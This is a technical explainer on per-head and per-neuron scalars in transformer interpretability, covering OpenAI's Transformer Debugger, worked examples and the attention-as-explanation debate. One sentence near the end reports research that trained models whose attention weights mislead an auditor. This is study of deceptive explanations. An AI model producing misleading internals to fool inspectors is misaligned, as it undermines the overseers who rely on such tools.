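# Per-head and per-neuron scalars in transformer interpretability: what they measure and what they miss

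## Attention heads, neurons and the numbers computed from them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts, at every position, what comes next. Almost all large language models are transformers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, part by part, how a trained network produces its outputs. In transformers, it largely studies attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time. Both handle vectors of dozens or hundreds of numbers, and a model has thousands or millions of these units, so researchers usually summarise a unit's behaviour with a single number, a scalar, whose possible meaning depends on what the unit computes.

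### From tokens to a prediction

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", otherwise. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and still commonly studied, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers each. It adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position.

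A token's residual stream starts as its embedding. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block, and every block computes a vector from the current stream and adds it back in. Because blocks only add to the stream, at any depth it equals the embedding plus the sum of everything earlier blocks have added. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe it as a communication channel. A unit in layer 2 can influence a unit in layer 9 by adding a vector that the later unit takes as input. Researchers say that units "read from" and "write to" the stream, and the vector a unit adds is its write vector.

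*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "A report about the Impressionists". The next word should be "has" rather than "have", because the subject is "report". The model predicts it from the residual stream of the last token, which initially holds only a piece of a plural noun and its position. Only attention heads can carry information about "report" from three words back, because no other part of the network connects one position with another.

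Before a block reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales a copy of it by subtracting the mean of the 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Interpretability researchers often leave normalisation out of their equations because they can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a scaling factor. But that factor varies from token to token, so a write vector of a given length has less effect at a position where the stream is already long.

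After the last layer the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each vocabulary entry. Out come 50,257 scores, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_w$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A logit is therefore meaningful only relative to other logits, and researchers often work with the difference between two of them, such as the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have". Because multiplication by the unembedding matrix is linear, each logit is a sum, ignoring the final normalisation and the bias terms, of one contribution from the last token's embedding and one from every unit that wrote at that position.

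### What a head writes

The attending token, $i$, is the token at which a head computes its output, and an attended-to token, $j$, is one from which the head takes information. GPT-2 and its successors are causal models, so $j$ can only be $i$ itself or an earlier token.

The head starts by working out how much each $j$ should count. One learned matrix turns the stream at $i$ into a query vector, and another turns the stream at each $j$ into a key vector. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant (8 in GPT-2 small, the square root of the 64 numbers in a key), gives a score for the pair. A softmax over all the permitted $j$ converts the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1. Meanwhile a third matrix, $W_V$, turns the stream at each $j$ into a value vector $v_j$, again with 64 numbers. The output matrix $W_O$ maps these back up to the 768 numbers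 of the stream, and the head's write at token $i$ is the weighted sum:

$$\text{write}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)$$

Suppose a head at "Impressionists" gives "report" a weight of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 over the remaining words. It then adds to the stream 0.7 times the mapped value vector of "report", plus some smaller terms. If the value vector of "report" encodes that the noun is singular, later units at the last position can use that information.

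The original description of the transformer instead stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately, with its own block of the matrix, and adding up the outputs. Without that equivalence, it would make little sense to talk about what one head wrote. They also stress that a head does two separable jobs. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information moves, so an attention weight measures only the first job.

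### What a neuron writes

Each MLP block of GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons. A neuron has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, both fixed once training ends. It takes the dot product of $w_{\text{in}}$ with the normalised stream at one token, adds a bias and passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$. The outcome is the neuron's activation $n_i$, and the write is

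$$\text{write}_i = n_i\, w_{\text{out}}, \qquad n_i = g(x_i \cdot w_{\text{in}} + b)$$

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives $g$ for GPT-2 as the GELU function, $g(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Large positive inputs pass through nearly unchanged, while negative inputs produce values between about −0.17 and zero. A GPT-2 neuron therefore either adds some positive multiple of its output vector or does very little.

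Current models mostly work otherwise. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds today's designs structurally close to GPT-2 but lists among the changes that a gated function called SwiGLU has replaced GELU. A gated neuron has a third weight vector, $w_{\text{gate}}$, and its activation is a product:

$$n_i = \text{Swish}(x_i \cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x_i \cdot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

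The neuron still writes $n_i$ times a fixed output vector. But the second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative, and the same neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore an arbitrary result of training, and a researcher who collects only the largest positive activations misses what the neuron does when its activation is negative.

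Attention heads have changed too. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes layers in which 48 or 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and in which a gate on each head adds one more factor to the head equation. Laguna's models are also mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through only some of a layer's MLP blocks. Neurons in the other blocks have no activation for that token. A head's output is still a weighted sum and a neuron's output is still a scaled vector, with extra factors.

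### One number per token, one number per token pair

Because $w_{\text{out}}$ never changes, a single number, the neuron's activation, determines everything the neuron writes at a given token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the same neuron at two different tokens as two separate nodes when tracing which parts of a model produce an answer.

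A neuron's activation determines what the neuron writes to the residual stream, because that write always lies along one line. No single number does this for an attention head, whose write in GPT-2 small can point anywhere in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. A head has one attention weight for each pair of attending and attended-to tokens, and even the full set of weights doesn't determine the direction of the write, which also depends on value vectors that differ from text to text. Any scalar for a head therefore omits some information about its write, and researchers have to choose which information to omit.

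Choosing a scalar for an attention head includes deciding whether to keep one number for each pair of tokens (a token-pair scalar) or to sum over the attended-to tokens, which gives one number per attending token, as with a neuron. How much the sum loses depends on the quantity. Attention weights sum to 1 for every head at every token, so their total carries no information. The attended-to tokens' contributions along a fixed direction sum exactly to the component of the head's write in that direction, but the total does not show which token supplied it or whether two large contributions cancelled. The lengths of the contributions do not sum to the length of the write, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can add up to a short one.

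### How many numbers there are

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a text of 100 tokens has 5,050 permitted pairs per head. Across all 144 heads, that gives 727,200 attention weights, and the neurons produce another 3,686,400 activations. The number of attention weights grows roughly with the square of the text's length, while the number of activations grows in proportion to the length. The two counts are equal at 511 tokens, and at the model's maximum of 1,024 tokens there are about 76 million attention weights and 38 million activations.

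GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so the table applies the same arithmetic to other models. The dimensions come from *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) for the two GPT-2 sizes and from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) for the larger models.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Neurons | Attention weights in 100 tokens | Neuron activations in 100 tokens |
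|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 144 | 36,864 | 727,200 | 3.7 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 384 | 98,304 | 1.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 5,120 | 2,293,760 | 25.9 million | 229 million |
| Mistral Large | 88 | 8,448 | 2,523,136 | 42.7 million | 252 million |

A transformer has too many attention heads and neurons for anyone to read through, so researchers compute one scalar for each unit and sort the units by it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 papers, describes the standard procedure, which is to score every unit with a scalar function and keep the units above a threshold or the top $k$. The same scalars help researchers find texts on which a unit is especially active and decide which units are worth testing in an experiment.

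### The choices behind a scalar

Defining a scalar requires choosing what quantity to take from the head or neuron, what target, if any, to measure it against, and which tokens and texts to average or sum over.

Activations, attention weights, write norms (the lengths of write vectors) and role scores can be computed without choosing a target output. A role score measures how closely a head's attention matches a pattern that the researcher fixed in advance. Other scalars are defined only relative to a target. The direct effect is the component of a write vector along the chosen target's direction, and activation times gradient multiplies an activation by the target's derivative with respect to it. For these scalars, the choice of target can matter as much as the choice of unit. For example, a head that carries the grammatical number of "report" might score high when the target is the logit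 of "has" minus that of "have", but close to zero when it is "has" minus "is", since both verbs are singular.

Averaging also hides information. Suppose a neuron raises a target by 2 on half of the texts in a dataset and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its mean score is 0, but the mean of its absolute scores is 2, and papers use both kinds of average. A neuron with an activation of 5 on one token in a thousand and 0 elsewhere has a maximum of 5 but a mean of 0.005, which looks negligible. Scores depend on the dataset too. Zhang and colleagues describe 2024 work by Lai and colleagues that averaged each neuron's activation over texts in one style and over texts in another, and took neurons with a clearly higher average for the first style as candidates for switching off. If the data never elicit a behaviour, the units responsible for it stay inactive and score low, so such a comparison misses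 them.

An average also makes most sense for a unit that does one kind of thing, but many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to or do several unrelated things. Ferrando and colleagues write that most neurons are polysemantic. A possible cause is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. One response is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature with its own activation at every token, and researchers hope that a feature stands for a single concept where a neuron mixes several. The rebuilding is imperfect, though, and the extra network takes computing time, which is part of why Arora and colleagues prefer to work with the neurons themselves.

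### Reading a number off and intervening

A researcher can read activations, attention weights and write norms off a single normal run of the model. This takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the output depended on a given head or neuron. Zhang and colleagues call such magnitudes a lightweight heuristic because a later layer may cancel even a very large write. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) raises the same objection to attention patterns and argues for changing what heads do instead of only observing them.

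The usual change is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input, and reruns the model. The resulting change in the model's output, with all later units recomputed, is the unit's total effect. This effect depends on the replacement value. Using zero removes the unit's whole output, including any part that is the same on every text, whereas using the average keeps that constant part and removes only what was particular to this input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that using zero can also put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and that later components can compensate for the missing one. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit was doing nothing.

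Ablation also takes a lot of compute. Testing every head and neuron of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 37,008 reruns for a single text, and Llama-3.1-70B would need about 2.3 million. Gradients require far less computation, since one backward pass gives the derivative of the target with respect to every activation. Multiplying each activation by its derivative estimates the effect of setting it to zero. This estimate comes from an unaltered run and is exact only where the output is linear in the activation, so researchers tend to use it, like the magnitudes, to choose which components to ablate.

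## OpenAI's Transformer Debugger: four scalars for the same unit

In March 2024 OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a program that computes scalars for the attention heads and neurons of a small language model and lets the user change individual activations and see the effects. Its public code exactly defines four common scalars: the attention weight or activation, the write norm, the direct effect, and activation times gradient. The four can rank the same units very differently because of how they are defined.

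### What the tool was for

OpenAI's Superalignment team announced *Transformer Debugger* on 12 March 2024. Its README lists Dan Mossing and ten colleagues as authors. They built the tool to investigate specific behaviours of small models, such as why a model outputs one token rather than another on a given prompt, or why a particular head attends to a particular token. The tool identifies the heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that contribute to the behaviour, shows automatically generated explanations of what activates each one, and traces the connections between them. Users can do all this, and intervene in the forward pass, before writing any code.

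The release covered GPT-2 models and autoencoders that OpenAI had trained on them. InfoQ (2024) reported that it also included the texts on which each neuron, head and autoencoder feature was most active. OpenAI's demonstration videos use GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to finish a sentence about two people with the right name.

Development seems to have stopped within three months of release. Ecosyste.ms lists the last code change as 4 June 2024, although OpenAI had not formally archived the repository by April 2025. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg*, an undated listing, shows the debugger as last updated a year earlier and TransformerLens, an open-source library for similar research, as updated the day before. The tool is now mainly of historical interest, but its definitions carry over to newer models with little change.

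### Which tokens each number belongs to

In the code, a "node" is any part of the model that has a scalar activation for each token or pair of tokens. Neurons, sparse-autoencoder features and heads are all nodes, although the code can treat what a head does with each pair of tokens as a separate item.

A head also computes several vectors along the way, and the code labels each quantity with the token or tokens it belongs to.

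| Quantity | Token it belongs to | Size in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Attending token | 64 numbers per head |
| Key | Attended-to token | 64 numbers per head |
| Value | Attended-to token | 64 numbers per head |
| Attention weight | Both | 1 number per head |
| Weighted sum of values | Attending token | 64 numbers per head |
| Neuron activation | The token the neuron is working on | 1 number per neuron |

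In "A report about the Impressionists", a head computes one value vector for "report", and every later token that attends to "report" uses that same vector. However, "about" and "Impressionists" can each give "report" a different attention weight. To compute its output at "Impressionists", the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The resulting 64 numbers are specific to "Impressionists" and no longer show how much came from "report".

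For this reason, the code has two versions of most head scalars. One uses the weighted values before the head sums them, which gives one number per token pair. The other uses the sum, which gives one number per attending token.

The code unrolls each head's permitted token pairs into one long list so that it can store their scalars in the same format as neuron activations. It can also rank entries of different kinds together, but the ranking only makes sense if the numbers share a unit. An attention weight of 0.7 can't be meaningfully compared with a neuron activation of 5. This problem doesn't affect write norms, direct effects or gradient scores.

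### The four formulas

Call the target $T$. It might be a difference of logits or the activation of a later unit. Let $r_i$ be the gradient of $T$ with respect to the residual stream at token $i$, taken just before the target reads the stream. This is a vector with one derivative for each number in the stream, and it gives the direction in which a small addition raises the target fastest. With the symbols of the earlier equations, the scalars are:

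| Scalar | Head, for attending token $i$ and attended-to token $j$ | Neuron at token $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight or activation | $a_{ij}$ | $n_i$ |
| Write norm | $a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert$ | $\lvert n_i \rvert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ |
| Direct effect | $a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot r_i$ | $n_i\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot r_i)$ |
| Activation times gradient | $a_{ij}\,\dfrac{\partial T}{\partial a_{ij}}$ | $n_i\,\dfrac{\partial T}{\partial n_i}$ |

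The write norm depends on both the weight or activation and the length of the vector it multiplies. A neuron with an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 0.1 writes a vector of length 0.5. A neuron with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 2 writes a vector of length 2, four times as long. For heads, the length of $v_j W_O$ varies from token to token, and other researchers have tested whether the write norm is a better guide than the attention weight.

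The direct effect also accounts for the direction of the write. A vector at right angles to $r_i$ scores zero whatever its length, and a vector that points against $r_i$ scores below zero. The direct effect also removes the ambiguity that Gerstner and Schütze found in gated neurons, whose activations have arbitrary signs, because flipping the signs of both the activation and the output vector leaves the score unchanged.

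The code computes a neuron's direct effect by multiplying the neuron's activation by a number that depends only on its fixed output vector and the target. For a head, the code has to start from all 64 numbers of the weighted value vector, because the attention weight doesn't determine the direction of the head's output.

A unit can only have a direct effect on a target that comes later in the model. In GPT-2, a head in layer 5 can directly affect a neuron in layer 5, but the neuron can't affect the head. The code sets these impossible effects to zero.

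Activation times gradient looks like a different kind of quantity, but it is closely related to the direct effect. Raising $a_{ij}$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\, v_j W_O$ to the stream at token $i$. Let $R_i$ be the gradient of the target with respect to the stream just after the unit has written to it, counting every route through later layers. Then the derivative of the target with respect to $a_{ij}$ is $(v_j W_O)\cdot R_i$, so

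$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial a_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot R_i, \qquad n_i\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial n_i} = n_i\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot R_i)$$

The direct effect and activation times gradient are both inner products of the same write vector with a gradient. The direct effect uses the gradient just before the target, and activation times gradient uses the gradient just after the unit. Activation times gradient is therefore the same whether a researcher treats the attention weight or the write norm as the head's activation. The write norm is the attention weight multiplied by $\lVert v_j W_O \rVert$, and the derivative with respect to the write norm is the derivative with respect to the weight divided by the same factor.

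### Choosing a target

To explain why the model outputs one token rather than another, users usually target the difference between the tokens' logits at the last position of the prompt. They can name several tokens on each side, and the code subtracts one group's average logit from the other's. The code can also subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the logits of the chosen tokens, which removes the arbitrary constant that all logits share.

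A third option is the probability of the chosen tokens, but this makes scores harder to compare between prompts, because the same change to a logit scores differently depending on the token's probability. The derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. A unit that adds 1 to that logit and changes nothing else therefore scores 0.25 when the token's probability is 0.5, but about 0.01 when it is 0.99.

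The target can also be a neuron, in which case $r_i$ is the neuron's input vector, scaled by the normalisation and by the slope of the nonlinear function at the neuron's current input. If the neuron is firmly off, the slope is close to zero, and so is the direct effect of every earlier unit, including any that is keeping the neuron off. The code can also target the neuron's input before the nonlinear function, which makes these effects visible.

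Explaining why a head attends to a token requires a target inside the head. Before the softmax, the score for a pair of tokens in GPT-2 small is $q_i\cdot k_j/8$. Ignoring normalisation, its gradient with respect to the residual stream is $k_j W_Q^\top/8$ at the attending token if the key is fixed, and $q_i W_K^\top/8$ at the attended-to token if the query is fixed. An earlier unit can therefore affect the score by writing at "Impressionists", which changes the query, or at "report", which changes the key. The code can trace effects through the query and key separately or together.

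The attention score doesn't depend on value vectors, so neither route shows where the information a head moves came from. To trace that information, the code uses the head's direct effect on a later unit or on the logits as the new target. The user can then see which earlier units shaped the value vector that produced the effect.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the target reads the first, so $r_i = (1, 0)$. A head attends to three tokens, A, B and C, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The tokens' mapped values, $v_j W_O$, are (0.1, 0), (3, 4) and (−6, 8). At the same position, a neuron has an activation of 1.5 and an output vector of (0, 2). Normalisation is held fixed.

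| | A | B | C | Whole head | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight or activation | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Write vector | (0.07, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.07, 1.6) | (0, 3) |
| Write norm | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 3 |
| Direct effect | 0.07 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.07 | 0 |

The head puts most of its attention weight on token A, but A's value vector is so short that it contributes almost nothing to the head's output. The write norms of B and C are each about 14 times as large as A's. The write norm doesn't distinguish B from C, although B raises the target and C lowers it by the same amount. The neuron has the largest write norm but no direct effect, because it writes entirely in the direction that doesn't affect the target.

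A's large weight keeps the contributions of B and C small, an effect that none of the four scalars for A in the table measures. When a user of the tool ablates a head, the code overwrites attention weights after the softmax, so the weights of the other tokens don't change. Setting A's weight to zero in this way removes (0.07, 0) from the head's write and lowers the target by 0.07, as the direct effect predicts. But if the head could not attend to A in the first place, the softmax would divide all of the attention between B and C, giving them weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The head would then write (0, 5.33), more than three times as long as its original write.

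### What summing over attended-to tokens loses

The "whole head" column has the same form as the neuron column, with one number for each attending token. For attention weights that number is always 1. For write norms it could be either the sum of the three separate norms, 2.07, or the norm of the summed write, about 1.60. The code uses the second, and the developers note in a comment that it is smaller than the first, though the two are equal if all the vectors point the same way. Most of the difference in the example comes from B and C, whose second components add up to 1.6 but whose first components, 0.6 and −0.6, cancel.

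Direct effects add up exactly because each one is an inner product with the same vector $r_i$, so the total of 0.07 correctly measures what the whole head does to the target on this text. However, a head that took only (0.07, 0) from A and nothing from elsewhere would have the same total. The sum can't distinguish that head from one with two opposed contributions, each more than eight times as large as the total.

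That difference matters when the text changes. Suppose another word replaces B, its mapped value is (0, 0), and the attention weights stay the same. The head's direct effect then falls from 0.07 to −0.53. A reader could have predicted this fall from the three separate numbers, but would probably have dismissed the head as unimportant after seeing only the original total.

The code can also sum absolute values, which partly solves the problem. In the example, this sum is 1.27. Comparing 1.27 with 0.07 shows that large contributions cancel, but not which tokens they come from.

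The source of a contribution can matter even when nothing cancels. Suppose two heads at "Impressionists" each raise the logit of "has" over "have" by 0.5, one drawing its contribution from "report" and the other from "Impressionists" itself. Their summed direct effects are identical, but the token-pair scores show that only the first head brought information from the subject of the sentence. A researcher needs to know this to explain how the model gets the grammar right.

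But keeping every pair separate can hide a head whose effect is spread across many tokens. If a head takes 0.02 from each of 50 tokens, its total direct effect is 1.0, larger than anything in the worked example. None of the 50 entries would come near the top of a ranked list of token pairs, so a researcher who looked only at the top entries would miss the head. The total is also fairer to compare with a neuron's direct effect, because a neuron's write at a token can't be broken down further by source.

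The code can also sum all the heads' contributions to a feature separately for each pair of tokens. It does this for sparse autoencoders that work on the output of a whole attention block, where one feature may depend on several heads. The result shows which tokens activated the feature, but not which heads contributed to it.

### How later layers separate the direct effect from the gradient score

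If no layer lies between a unit and its target, the gradient just after the unit is the same as the gradient just before the target. With the normalisation fixed, $R_i = r_i$, and activation times gradient equals the direct effect. In the example, both scalars would be 0.07 for the head and 0 for the neuron.

When there are later units in between, the chain rule adds a term for each one:

$$R_i = r_i + \sum_{m} \frac{\partial T}{\partial m}\,\rho_{m,i}$$

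Here $m$ runs over the activations of the later units, including the queries, keys and values of later heads. The derivative $\partial T/\partial m$ includes the effect of $m$ on the target through every route. The vector $\rho_{m,i}$ is the direction that $m$ reads directly from the stream at token $i$.

Taking the inner product of both sides with a unit's write vector splits activation times gradient into the direct effect plus one term for each later unit. The code also computes these terms, as scores for the connections between pairs of units. A single gradient calculation gives the scores from many earlier units to one later unit, and a similar calculation that runs forwards gives the scores from one earlier unit to many later ones.

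We now add a later neuron to the worked example, with input vector (0, 0.5), bias −1 and output vector (1, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If nothing else has written to the stream, the stream holds (0.07, 4.6). The later neuron's input is then 0.5 × 4.6 − 1 = 1.3, so it is active and adds 1.3 to the number that the target reads.

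The direct effects of the head and the earlier neuron are still 0.07 and 0. But a write along the second number now reaches the target through the later neuron, so $R_i = (1, 0) + (0, 0.5) = (1, 0.5)$. Activation times gradient becomes 0.07 for A, 1.0 for B and −0.2 for C, for a head total of 0.87. The earlier neuron's score rises from 0 to 1.5, which is higher than the whole head's.

The two scalars also add up differently across units. In the example, the target is 1.37, and the direct effects of the head, the earlier neuron and the later neuron are 0.07, 0 and 1.3. These sum to the target, so each is a share of it. The gradient scores are 0.87, 1.5 and 1.3, which sum to 3.67. This total is larger because gradient scores count the same influence at every stage. The later neuron's score includes what it writes, and the earlier units' scores also include their part in activating it.

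The gradient score is only approximate, even as an estimate of what would happen without a unit. Setting the earlier neuron's activation to zero reduces the later neuron's input to −0.2 and switches it off. The target falls by 1.3 rather than the estimated 1.5, because the gradient doesn't account for the bend in the ReLU. The estimate from the direct effect was no change. Researchers have found larger errors of both kinds in real models by checking direct effects and gradient scores against ablation.

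A unit's direct effect also depends on its position. A logit difference at the end of a prompt is computed from the last token's residual stream, so units that write at earlier tokens have a direct effect of exactly zero on it. A neuron at "report" that writes "singular" into the stream might be essential for predicting "has", but its influence has to pass through a later head that attends to "report". Activation times gradient can detect this indirect influence. A researcher who uses only direct effects would have to trace the path in steps, by making that later head the next target.

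### How normalisation separates them

Fixing the normalisation means treating its divisor as a constant, although the divisor depends on everything in the residual stream. The code has a setting for this. If a researcher fixes the divisor when computing direct effects but not when computing gradients, the two scalars can differ even for a unit in the last layer.

A small example with RMSNorm shows how much they can differ. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), a unit in the last layer contributed (1.5, 2) of that, and the target is the first number after normalisation. The root mean square of 3 and 4 is about 3.54, so the target is 3/3.54, or about 0.85. With the divisor fixed, the unit's direct effect is 1.5/3.54, or about 0.42, half of the target.

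If the gradient includes the divisor, the unit scores zero. For a target that reads direction $u$ from a stream $x$, with a root mean square of $\sigma$, the full gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(u - \frac{u\cdot x}{x\cdot x}\,x\right)$$

The second term cancels any write that points the same way as the stream itself. This correctly predicts the effect of removing the unit. Without its write, the stream is (1.5, 2), which has half the length but the same direction, so normalisation produces the same vector as before. The score of 0.42 is also correct, as the share of the target that the unit supplied. Researchers should let the divisor vary to predict an ablation and keep it fixed to get shares that add up to the target.

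## Attention weights and the information that moves between tokens

Researchers often display attention weights as a heat map over a text, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest colour. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call this the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions. The darkest words are the ones the model relied on most only if the vectors at those positions are long enough to matter and hold information about the words printed there, and the rest of the network uses that information.

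### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran what they believed was the first formal test of this assumption. Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs, not transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each. In these models, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions.

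They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction when they removed the word. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the average correlation with attention was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for removal. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the average was between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and removal generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

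Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of a trained model and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to "waste", but randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. They often found such alternatives, but rarely for summaries of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in those summaries reveal the diagnosis.

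Different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Suppose the final layer assigns scores of 2, 2 and −1 to the vectors at three words. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 produce a weighted average score of 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, although the two heat maps highlight different words. Each word's contribution is its weight times its score, and a heat map shows only the weight.

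Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to one number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. The alternative weights also hadn't come from a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

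They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Giving every word the same weight reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. They dropped both news datasets because they could learn little about attention by changing weights that a model doesn't need. They also retrained the models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, this alone produced quite different weights, so the large differences in Jain and Wallace's search were less surprising for those patients.

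Next, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If a set of weights gives informative words more weight, it should help this network too. They compared equal weights, weights that the simple network learned, weights from the LSTM, and weights from an adversary, a second LSTM trained to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights. The table gives the F1 scores. SST is a collection of short film-review sentences.

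| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights clearly identify useful words, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights are much worse at doing so. This shows that heavily weighted words are informative about the correct answer, but not that the LSTM based its answer on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that adversaries exist by training, on all four tasks, a model with substantially different attention and about the same F1 score as the original. They concluded that attention may offer a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers looking for the one true explanation should be cautious.

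Later work tied the disagreement more closely to the task and to how a model was trained. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models whose attention weights could mislead an auditor, which avoids the objection that no model had produced the misleading weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) ran a retest with a trained adversary, which found different weights for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention weights may therefore be easy to manipulate partly because some tasks have only two possible answers.

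### Multiplying the weight by the length of the value

A token with a large attention weight can contribute little if its value vector is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured how often this happens by comparing the weight with the write norm for each pair of tokens.

They studied BERT-base, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads that reads text in both directions and learns to fill in masked words. Its input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that BERT's heads put large weights on separators, but that changing these weights didn't affect the model's predictions of masked words. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the other tokens contain no useful information for it to collect.

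Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on the same 992 Wikipedia extracts. They also found large attention weights on the classification token, separators, commas and full stops, but the write norms for these tokens were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the value vector was −0.69, so the heads tended to give the most weight to the shortest vectors. There was almost no correlation for ordinary tokens (−0.06). This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion and explains why changing the weights on separators had so little effect.

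Value vectors were also shorter for common words. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value vector and 0.06 with its attention weight. A heat map of attention weights therefore doesn't show one way BERT reduces the influence of words like "the".

Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22% of their mean. Attention weights can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so this variation is unlikely to change the ranking of two ordinary words with very different weights. Correcting for length matters most for special tokens and punctuation, which receive much of the attention.

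The same researchers also trained a German-to-English translation model and tried to infer from its attention which German word each English word corresponded to, counting errors against reference alignments. When they matched German words to the English word the model had just read in, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with write norms. Much of this improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which had large weights but short value vectors. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

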